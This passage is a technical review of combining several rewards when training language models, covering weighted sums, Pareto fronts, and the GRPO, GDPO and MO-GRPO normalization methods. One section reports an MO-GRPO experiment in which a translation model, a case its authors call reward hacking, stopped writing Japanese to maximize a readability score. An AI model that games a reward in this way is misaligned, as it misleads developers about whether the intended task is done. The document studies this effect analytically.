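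Adding a constant to a reward does not change the optimal policy, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt, because only differences between responses to the same prompt matter. For example, a reward model that scores every answer to hard questions three points too low has the same optimal policy as an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

The policy also changes smoothly with the weights. If one weight wⱼ increases and the others stay the same, the average of reward i changes at a rate of

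Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)/β

where the covariance is taken over responses from the current optimum and then averaged over prompts. Since the covariance of a reward with itself is never negative, raising a reward's own weight cannot lower its average. It can lower the average of another reward if responses that score well on one tend to score badly on the other. With a small β, the changes are still smooth but can be very steep.

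If the weights add up to 1, the optimum can also be written as a product of single-reward optima:

π\*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ

Here πᵢ is the best policy for reward i alone, with the same β and reference model. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this to avoid retraining for every choice of weights. They train one model for each reward and combine the models' predictions while generating text.

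Adding up the DPO losses for different objectives, as Zhong and colleagues do, is not the same as adding up the rewards. Suppose 99% of people prefer response A to B for helpfulness, but only 20% prefer it for harmlessness. In DPO's model of preferences, the reward differences are the log-odds, 4.60 and −1.39. Their equally weighted average is 1.60, which corresponds to an 83% preference for A. If both datasets contain the same pairs equally often, adding up the losses instead averages the percentages, which gives 59.5%. Another method, MODPO, is designed to optimize the weighted reward. According to Shi and colleagues, it uses the output of a model already trained on the first objective as that objective's reward, and includes it in the DPO loss for the second.

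### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. They score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. With equal weights, the first two have a weighted reward of 0.5 and the compromise has 0.4. The optimum gives the compromise a probability of

1 / (1 + 2 exp(0.1/β))

| Penalty β | Probability of each extreme response | Probability of the compromise | Average of each reward |
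|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.469 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.484 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 0.500 |

As the penalty approaches zero, so does the probability of the compromise. For any weights and any penalty, the optimal policy gives the compromise a probability below its original one third, because at least one of the extremes always has a higher weighted reward.

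This outcome is right if the goal is a high average on each reward. Always giving the compromise earns 0.4 on both rewards, while choosing between the extremes by coin flip averages 0.5 on both. The untrained reference model also beats the compromise, averaging 0.467.

The example also shows why weights are hard to interpret. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the intended behavior from weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In the example, these weights give the first response a probability of 43% and the second 26% if the penalty is 1, but 96% and less than 1% if the penalty is 0.1.

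A similar effect occurs over the course of training if nothing penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Lu and Jiang analyze an idealized training step that maximizes the weighted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηr(y)), where r(y) is the weighted reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t steps, the policy is therefore the one that would be optimal with a penalty of 1/(tη) for moving away from the starting model. A hundred steps of size 0.01 correspond to a penalty of 1, and a thousand steps to 0.1. Stopping early thus preserves some of the compromise responses. Real updates to a network only approximate these steps.

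### Do fixed weights miss part of the front?

Yining Lu, Wang and colleagues write that linear scalarization with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". They say the problem is especially serious when a language model trains on its own responses, because random responses and a large network make the relation between the model's parameters and its average rewards highly nonlinear and nonconvex. (Yining Lu also wrote the 2026 paper with Jiang, but is not the Lu of the 2023 convexity proof.)

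*One Model for All* (2026) similarly says that weighted sums often fail to find solutions in nonconvex regions of the front. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports irregular results from exploring trade-offs with a weighted sum and attributes them to the nonconvexity of networks with billions of parameters. Ambadkar and colleagues take the opposite view for discounted decision processes with stationary policies. They say that the achievable values in this setting form a convex polytope and that suitable weights exist.

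Maximizing a weighted sum misses points in dents in the Pareto front, but a language model's nonlinearity doesn't imply that its front has dents. The front depends on which average rewards are achievable, and even a very nonlinear network can have a convex set of achievable averages. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives a response with rewards (1, 0) with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and otherwise gives a response with rewards (0, 1). The average rewards are nonlinear in θ, but the achievable averages form a straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

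If all output distributions are available, randomizing over outputs makes the set of achievable average rewards convex, as it does for stochastic policies in general.

The 2025 experiments don't show dents either. The paper's main evidence is that adjusting the weights during training produced models that dominated those trained with fixed weights. But a dominated model also has a lower weighted sum, so the fixed-weight model had not maximized its own objective, at least if the test results reflect the training rewards. A dent would instead have left gaps between fixed-weight models that were all Pareto optimal. The experiments may still be a good reason to adjust weights during training, because they suggest that fixed weights make the optimization harder.

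Lu and Jiang (2026) acknowledge that linear scalarization can recover the full Pareto front in principle, but they note that the guarantees from the 2023 proof rely on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability.

### Panacea's theorem and its assumptions

Zhong and colleagues claim the opposite of the 2025 paper. Panacea is a single language model that takes the weights as an input, and their Theorem 4.1 says that it recovers the entire Pareto front with either a weighted sum or Chebyshev scalarization. The theorem makes two assumptions:

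- For every choice of weights, training reaches the maximum of the combined objective.
- For any given weights, the model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

The proof for the weighted sum relies on the claim that, when two policies are mixed at random, the value of each objective is exactly the average of its values under the two policies, weighted by the mixing probabilities. This would make the set of achievable values convex.

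This is correct for average rewards, but each of Panacea's objectives for RLHF also includes the KL penalty, which does not average in this way. In the three-response example, with a penalty coefficient of 1, a policy that always gives the first response has a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, so its two objectives are (−0.10, −1.10). Always giving the second response yields (−1.10, −0.10). The midpoint of these is (−0.60, −0.60), but a policy that flips a coin between the two responses has a KL divergence of only 0.41, which yields (0.09, 0.09).

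The conclusion holds despite the error, because mixing two policies always gives at least the average of their values on every objective, so the Pareto front still doesn't curve inward. The same argument works for supervised fine-tuning, where the objective is the average log-probability of example responses. For DPO, the argument requires averaging the two policies' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities.

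In RLHF, the penalty for departing from the reference model strengthens the result. Each choice of weights has exactly one optimum, so that optimum is always Pareto optimal for the penalized objectives. These are not quite the objectives that users care about, however, and a policy that is Pareto optimal for them can still be dominated on the rewards alone. In the three-response example, a coin flip between the extremes averages 0.5 on each reward, while the optimum at equal weights and a penalty of 1 averages 0.469 because the penalty keeps it close to the reference model.

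The second of Zhong and colleagues' two assumptions is false if taken literally, though they call both easy to satisfy. Panacea changes a pretrained model through small added matrices. For a model with seven billion parameters, the researchers put a comparable set of matrices at nearly 20 million parameters. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token responses, so 20 million parameters cannot set all of their probabilities independently.

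With the KL penalty, however, the theorem requires only that the model can produce the optimal distribution for each choice of weights. This weaker condition is more plausible, but neither the theorem nor the size of the network guarantees it. The first assumption also concerns what training achieves, which is assumed rather than proved.

### What a network can represent

A model that cannot represent every distribution may have a front with dents. Suppose a response has two parts, the reasoning and the answer, and each can be in English or French. One reward is 1 if both parts are in English, and the other is 1 if both are in French. Now take a model that chooses the language of each part independently, with probability p for English. Its average rewards are

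(p², (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.5 the average rewards are (0.25, 0.25), well below the line between the two extremes. A weighted sum of these averages is always highest at p = 0 or p = 1, so no fixed weights lead to a model that uses both languages.

A model that remembers the language of its reasoning can choose a language once and stick to it, which gives average rewards of (0.5, 0.5). Real language models see everything they have written so far, so they can do this. They may have subtler limitations, for example because a change that improves answers to one prompt also affects answers to others. Experiments are needed to determine whether such limitations produce dents of any practical size in the Pareto front, since the nonlinear relationship between parameters and rewards doesn't settle this.

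### What training reaches

Lu and Jiang studied a different problem, which they call cross-objective interference, in which some objectives improve while another falls well below its earlier peak. They trained small models on math problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using their own method and nine others, including a fixed weighted sum and smooth Chebyshev scalarization. Of the 30 runs on three models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models.

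On the Qwen2.5 models, methods designed for dents in the Pareto front did not do much better than the weighted sum, even though the methods were equally able to represent good policies. Eight of the nine methods lost at least 0.10 from their peak accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn at all. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed weighted sum showed interference, and its accuracy fell by 0.20. But weighted sums with changing weights also avoided the drop, so this result doesn't point to a dent. The comparison also rests on a single run per method.

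A second experiment tested whether combining the objectives caused the drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone and 0.359 when trained on all three rewards with fixed weights. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 in the first case and 0.141 in the second, so most of the drop came from combining the objectives. The weighted sum may still have increased, since gains in conciseness and clarity can outweigh a loss of accuracy.

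Part of the explanation is a rule that Lu and Jiang call the covariance law. In a small idealized training step, the average of a reward changes by approximately

η × Cov(that reward, the weighted reward)

In the three-response example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the covariance of the second reward with the weighted reward is about −0.031 at the start. The second reward's average therefore falls from the first step, even though its weight is positive. At the optimum for a penalty of 1, the average has fallen from 0.467 to 0.435.

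The law explains some of the experimental results but not the main one. When a model was trained to follow instructions, helpfulness declined, and the covariance of helpfulness was negative on 42% of the prompts. On the math problems, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes only one step at a time.

They also prove that training converges under certain conditions, but the guarantee is weak when the model assigns the best response a low probability. This is usual for long responses, because even a good answer is one of a huge number of possible wordings. The same difficulty arises with any single score, linear or not. The proof is therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for establishing that training will find the optimum.

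### Greedy decoding and individual responses

The formula for the optimum describes a model that samples its responses. Greedy decoding instead picks the most probable token at every step, which makes the policy deterministic. In the three-response example, if each response is a single token, greedy decoding always gives the first response when its weight is above 0.5 and the second when it is below, and never gives the compromise.

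The averages over many prompts can still change gradually, because the choice flips at different weights for different prompts. Shi and colleagues, whose method uses greedy decoding, varied the weights in steps of 0.1 on a task of summarizing Reddit posts. Their front generally lay above that of models retrained on the weighted reward. In theory, retraining should find the best policy for those weights, so this is another sign that actual training runs fall short of the optimum. The retrained models did better, however, on a task that balanced harmlessness and humor.

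A convex front of averages is also of little help to a user who cares about each response (the ESR criterion). Suppose the user's utility is the lower of the two scores, so that both extreme responses are worth 0 and the compromise is worth 0.4. The reference model has an average utility of 0.133. Training on the equally weighted sum lowers it to 0.125 at a penalty of 1 and to 0.062 at a penalty of 0.1, so optimizing the sum more strongly makes the model worse for this user.

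Training for ESR avoids this by using the minimum of each response's scores as the reward. The probability of the compromise is then 43% at a penalty of 1 and 96% at 0.1. The KL formula still applies because the minimum of the two scores is itself a reward.

Panacea's Chebyshev version mixes up the two criteria. The theorem applies the Chebyshev function to each objective's average, but the objective that Zhong and colleagues give for RLHF applies it to the scores of each response and then averages the results. In the three-response example, with equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1), the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for each extreme and 0.3 for the compromise. As the penalty approaches zero, training on this RLHF objective therefore produces a model that always gives the compromise. That suits a user who wants every response to be balanced, but the model's average scores of (0.4,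 0.4) are not on the Pareto front that training should recover under the theorem. Zhong and colleagues found the Chebyshev version less suitable for RLHF than for DPO for a different reason. The function needs the highest possible reward as its ideal point, and that is hard to determine.

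## How reward scales and normalization change the effective weights

Two rewards weighted 0.5 each rarely have equal influence on a language model. Training compares the model's sampled responses, so a reward affects training only to the extent that their scores on it differ.

### Weight times spread

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to the same prompt. Their helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2, and their brevity scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If both weights are 0.5, a typical difference in helpfulness changes the weighted sum by 1, while one in brevity changes it by 0.1, so helpfulness mostly determines which responses training favors. A reward's effective weight is its assigned weight times its standard deviation. For brevity to have the same effective weight as helpfulness here, its assigned weight would have to be ten times as large.

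A reward's effective weight depends on how much its scores vary among responses to the same prompt. A reward that can range from −3 to 3 has no effect on a prompt where every response gets the same score. The spread also changes as the model learns. If a share p of the responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.5 at p = 50% to 0.22 at p = 95%.

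If the rewards share a real unit, such as money, the one with the larger spread should have more influence, because there is more to gain from it. But scores from different reward models usually have arbitrary units, so their relative influence is arbitrary too.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for translation quality and one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the quality scores. Under GRPO, a Llama model with three billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

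The researchers compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, and with their own method, MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to those of the untrained model.

| Training | Translation quality | Readability | Sum | Win rate |
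|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

GRPO reached the highest equally weighted sum of rewards, both here and with the two other models Ichihara and colleagues trained on this task. It therefore optimized the objective it was given, although they call its behavior reward hacking. The equal weights were wrong for these reward scales, and MO-GRPO got better results from the judge because it changed the trade-off.

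### What GRPO does with the sum

With several rewards, GRPO first adds them up and then normalizes the total. The advantage of a response is

A = Σₖ wₖ(rₖ − mean of rₖ) / σ

where the means are over the group of responses to the same prompt and σ is the standard deviation of the group's weighted sums. Because every reward has the same denominator, the division doesn't change their relative pull.

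The reward with the largest scale dominates the numerator, so it would dominate even without any division. The shared denominator changes how much each prompt counts, because it gives every group updates of about the same size, however much its responses differ. Some papers, including *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), instead argue that the shared denominator lets the largest-scale reward dominate.

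The same paper also describes a danger in dividing by σ. Conflicting rewards can cancel out and leave σ very small, so that noise gets a large advantage. Suppose four responses have total scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1.01, because each does well on one reward and badly on the other. GRPO gives the last response an advantage of 1.73, although it leads by only 0.01.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *GDPO*. Researchers at NVIDIA and their collaborators released the method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, in January 2026. The paper's example has two responses (rollouts) and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2.

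| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Equal totals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Liu and colleagues compare two responses, one of which satisfies neither reward. They argue that the other should get a stronger signal if it satisfies both rewards than if it satisfies only one. GRPO gives it the same advantage in both cases, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage when it satisfies both.

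In the example, GRPO loses information about size, but both methods give the higher advantage to the same response in every row. GRPO discards size even with a single reward, since scores of 0 and 1 lead to the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2. Leaving out the division also restores the distinction, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they count the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce in larger groups, they find that leaving out the division adds only a few, while GDPO adds many.

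Having more distinct advantage values is not necessarily better. If a developer values two rewards equally, a response that earns only the first should tie with one that earns only the second. Liu and colleagues' example with three responses is also mistaken. The first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), so all totals are 1 and GRPO gives no signal. GDPO gives no signal at equal weights either, because its advantages for the two rewards, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), add up to zero. The paper says that GDPO's advantages would be nonzero, which is true only for each reward separately.

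### Dividing each reward by its own spread

GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them:

A = Σₖ wₖ(rₖ − mean of rₖ)/σₖ

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k alone. GDPO then normalizes these sums over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge. The step divides every sum in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the relative weights. MO-GRPO is the same method without the batch step or the separate weights.

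The formula shows that GDPO multiplies each raw reward by wₖ/σₖ, which is therefore its effective weight on that prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1 with a nominal weight of 1, the effective weight in a group of 16 is as follows. (These figures divide by 16 when computing the standard deviation. The two-response example uses the other convention, which divides by one less than the group size.)

| Responses that earn the reward | Standard deviation | Effective weight |
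|---|---|---|
| 1 or 15 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | no effect |

GRPO sums the weighted rewards before normalizing within each prompt's group of responses. The trade-off between raw rewards is therefore the same for every prompt, but each reward's influence on the advantage depends on how much it varies within the group. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before summing, so the weights set how much influence each reward has. The amount of one raw reward that offsets a unit of another then changes from prompt to prompt, because the rewards' standard deviations change.

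This can change which response is better. Suppose responses to a math problem earn two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. Of 16 responses, 8 are correct and 15 are within the limit.

| Response | Number | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Wrong and short | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |

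Under GRPO, the wrong short answers tie with the correct long one, as equal weights imply. Under GDPO, the correct long answer scores by far the lowest, because breaking the length limit is rare in this group. If only one response were correct and half were short enough, a correct long answer would instead score higher than a wrong short one, at 2.87 to 0.74. No fixed weights give both rankings, so GDPO does not maximize any single weighted sum of the rewards.

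For very large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, one can work out what it maximizes instead. Ignoring clipping, the KL penalty and the scaling of updates, the average update for each reward follows the slope of its success rate p divided by √(p(1 − p)). This is the slope of

2 arcsin √p

GDPO thus maximizes a weighted sum of this function over rewards and prompts. For each prompt, this objective is a nonlinear utility of the average rewards (the SER criterion). Raising a success rate from 0% to 10% or from 90% to 100% adds 0.64 to the utility, but raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20.

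Normalizing each reward also makes its scale irrelevant, as Ichihara and colleagues prove. Developers no longer need to match the scales of their reward models by hand, but they lose any priority they built into the size of a reward. For instance, Magistral's bonus of 0.1 for keeping to one language would affect training as much as a reward of 1 for the same behavior. A developer who wants a small bonus has to put the 0.1 into the weights.

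Rewards normalized to the same scale can still have unequal influence if some of them are correlated. Ichihara and colleagues measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, these correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO, but 0.71 for both under MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately. If two of three rewards are duplicates and the third is uncorrelated with them, the paper's formula for MO-GRPO gives 0.89 for each duplicate and 0.45 for the third. Splitting one goal into several similar rewards therefore increases its influence even after normalization.

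### NVIDIA's tests on tool calling, mathematics and code

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. They trained the models for 100 steps with four responses per question. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test.

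| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model earned about as much correctness reward in training as with GDPO but never learned the format. The larger scale of the correctness reward can't be the whole reason, because the model did learn the format with ordinary GRPO, which adds up the same rewards. The reason may be that, without the division, groups whose responses differ only in format get much smaller updates than groups that differ in correctness, while ordinary GRPO gives them full-size updates. Leaving out the division doesn't always fail, since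 it had a higher win rate than GRPO with all three models in the Japanese translation tests.

The mathematics experiments used two rewards, each either 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Three models trained for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. The table gives their accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with the share of responses over the limit in parentheses.

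| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. However, GDPO left all three models slightly or clearly less accurate than before training. On the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO, while with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

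These results differ in kind from the translation results. When GDPO does better than GRPO on both rewards, the benefit cannot come only from a different trade-off. GRPO seems not to have fully optimized its own objective, like the dominated fixed-weight models in the previous section.

For code, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps and tested it on four collections of programming problems. With rewards for passing tests and for being short, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO, with similar numbers of overlong responses. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO had fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs in all four collections. On CodeContests, for example, both methods passed 65.6% of tests, but 15.8% of GDPO's responses were overlong and 2.5% had bugs, compared with 19.3% and 3.9%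 for GRPO.

Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs only for tool calling, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences in mathematics and code would recur if training were repeated.

### When cutting a weight changes little

Liu and colleagues also tried to make length matter less in training the 7B model by lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. As the length weight fell to 0.5, the share of overlong responses on AIME changed by at most 0.4 points with GRPO and 1.3 points with GDPO, and did not always rise. It rose clearly only at 0.25.

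They attribute this to difficulty. Staying short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learns it first whatever the weights. With GRPO, normalization may also play a part. If all responses to a problem are wrong, or all are right, they differ only in length, and the weight on length cancels:

w(r − mean)/(wσ) = (r − mean)/σ

On such problems, a weight of 0.25 pushes the model toward short answers as strongly as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the smaller weight in its sum, so these problems count for less relative to others. However, the experiments used dynamic sampling, which can discard such groups, so the cancellation may explain only a little.

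Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. At equal weights, a correct short answer then scores 2, a correct long answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of length. The combined score becomes a nonlinear utility of each response (the ESR criterion) rather than a weighted sum of the two original rewards. The table shows the 7B model's results on AIME, again with overlong responses in parentheses.

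| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Only for correct short answers | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

With GDPO, this raised accuracy above the 55.4% measured before training, and far fewer responses were too long. GRPO improved accuracy on only one of the five benchmarks, AIME. GDPO improved it on three, left it unchanged on one and lowered it by 0.4 points on the last. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong responses with both methods, which made the weight easier to use.

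### Ranks and correlations instead

Two later papers replace the division by the standard deviation. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, train a model to talk with a simulated dementia patient. Their method, T²-GRPO, rewards both the whole conversation and each turn, for example for a drop in the patient's distress. Many responses tie on the turn rewards. If one response out of 16 scores 1 and the rest score 0, standardizing gives each of the 15 tied responses −0.26, which the researchers consider an unfair penalty.

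T²-GRPO replaces each reward by its rank in the group, scaled to run from −1 to 1, with tied responses sharing a rank. In the example, the best response gets 1 and the others get −0.07. The bonus and the penalty are both smaller, but their ratio is still 15 to 1. For any reward of 0 or 1, these ranks equal the reward minus its group mean, times N/(N − 1) for a group of N. In a group of 16, the effective weight is therefore 1.07 times the nominal weight, however many responses earn the reward. This removes the variation that GDPO introduces. For rewards with many levels, ranking discards the size of the differences.

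T²-GRPO also has a safety veto, which gives any conversation with a serious safety violation a fixed negative advantage. The full method scored 0.82 for caregiving quality on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for GDPO, and had violations in 2.1% of conversations, compared with 7.6%. Using ranks in GDPO without the other changes raised quality to 0.77 and barely changed the violation rate (7.4%), so most of the improvement came from the turn rewards and the veto. A language model judged both quality and violations, though human annotators also preferred T²-GRPO's conversations.

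*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the developer's exchange rate between rewards. It uses the same numerator as GRPO but divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. This prevents a reward with a large scale from dominating the denominator, as it can in GRPO, but such a reward still has more influence because the numerator is unchanged. When only one reward varies, the denominator is 1, so the method is the same as GRPO without division by the standard deviation. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate on code at all four model sizes tested, which is further evidence that dividing by the standard deviation of the raw rewards is not essential.

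### Tests outside the original group

Several other groups have compared GDPO with GRPO on their own tasks. Song and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both included the two methods as baselines. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared them on answering questions with a search engine, using rewards for the answer, for sending several queries at once and for extracting the right information from the results. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) compared them on describing images, using rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing.

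| Task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3B base model | Correct answers | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| Search, 3B instruction-tuned model | Correct answers | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| Search, 7B base model | Correct answers | 40.3% | 44.5% |
| Search, 7B instruction-tuned model | Correct answers | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Image descriptions, 3B model | DCScore (accuracy and completeness) | 38.0 | 52.0 |
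| Dementia care, 9B model | Caregiving quality | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Dementia care, 9B model | Safety violations | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| Code, 0.5B model | Problems solved | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| Code, 1.5B model | Problems solved | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| Code, 3B model | Problems solved | 43.29% | 43.41% |
| Code, 7B model | Problems solved | 47.28% | 48.88% |

Researchers outside NVIDIA have also found gains from normalizing each reward separately, though on code there was almost no difference at three of the four sizes. (Hu and colleagues work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as do two of GDPO's authors, but the papers share no authors.) *Two is better than one* (2026) also found an advantage with a 1.5B model. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalization but drifted down when the rewards were summed first.

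The difference is largest for image descriptions because GRPO made the model worse than before training, when it scored 43.3. Its descriptions also became shorter, averaging 96 in length, compared with 131 before training and 203 with GDPO. A short description gives a model fewer chances to make mistakes, so GRPO may have improved accuracy at the expense of completeness. Ye and colleagues instead blame GRPO's inability to distinguish responses whose rewards have the same sum. They prove that GRPO has this limitation, but any weighted sum has it. GDPO also reduces each response to one number, so it produces ties too, but between different responses.

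In the search comparison, the rewards for sending several queries and for extracting information were 0.1 each, while the reward for the answer could reach 1. GDPO's normalization cancels this tenfold difference, so GDPO emphasized the two small rewards far more than GRPO did, unless the separate weights compensated. Some of the gain may come from this change in emphasis, which a developer could also get from GRPO by making the small rewards larger. The closest control for this is NVIDIA's experiment with different length weights. Liu and colleagues report that GDPO had the better trade-off between accuracy and length at every weight they tried.

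Not everyone has had success with GDPO. Its chapter in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training models on one or a few GPUs, is subtitled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". The formula suggests one way GDPO could fail. If minor rewards have nominal weights close to that of the main reward, each has a comparable influence, even if the developer meant it to matter little.

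## When a high score on one reward offsets a failure on another

In any weighted sum, a high enough score on one reward can offset a failure on another. Normalizing the rewards changes how high that score must be. Suppose a model can answer a medical question in two ways. Response A scores 3 on helpfulness and −1 on safety, while response B scores 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety. With a weight of 1 on each reward, A gets 2 and B gets 1.5, so training favors A.

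Whether this compensation is a fault depends on what the scores mean. A may well be the better answer if −1 stands for a missing reminder to see a doctor, but if it stands for a dangerous dose, no amount of helpfulness makes up for it. Many safe responses can also offset a few harmful ones in the average. That is acceptable to someone who cares only about average scores (the SER criterion), but not to someone who needs every response to be good enough (ESR).

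### Passing each score through a log-sigmoid

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose transforming the scores before adding them. Their method turns each score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then adds the logarithms of these probabilities.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Sum after log-sigmoid | Probability of being good on both |
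|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1.36 | 26% |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.79 | 46% |

The order reverses, and the last column shows why. In the usual model of pairwise preferences, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first. If a reference response scores 0, a person prefers A to it with probability 95% on helpfulness and 27% on safety. Wang and colleagues call a response good on a criterion if a person would prefer it to the reference response on that criterion. If the judgments are independent, the probability that A is good on both criteria is the product of the two probabilities, 26%, and the sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of that product.

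When the KL penalty's coefficient β is 1 and the reward is the log-sigmoid sum, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by the probability that the response is good on every criterion. This is an ESR method because it transforms each response's scores before averaging.

The derivation requires judgments of helpfulness and safety to be independent only for a given prompt and response, so helpful responses may still tend to be less safe. Even this weaker assumption can fail. If half of all people would call a response helpful and half would call it safe, the formula puts the chance of both at 25%. The true figure is 50% if they are the same people and 0% if they are different people.

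Developers must also measure each score relative to that of a sensible reference response. A reward model may score every response to a prompt too high by the same amount, and comparisons between those responses don't reveal the error. This shift doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the responses, but it can change their ranking under the log-sigmoid. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to the prompt.

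The slope of log σ(x) is σ(−x), the probability that the response is not good on that count. For response A this is 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.73 for safety, so a small gain in safety counts about 15 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. Chebyshev and Gini functions also give more weight to the weaker objective, but the log-sigmoid does so gradually. When both scores are far below their references, both slopes are close to 1, so a higher score on one reward can again offset a lower score on the other. For example, a response scoring −6 and −1 gets −7.32, which is higher than the −8.04 for a response scoring −4 on both.

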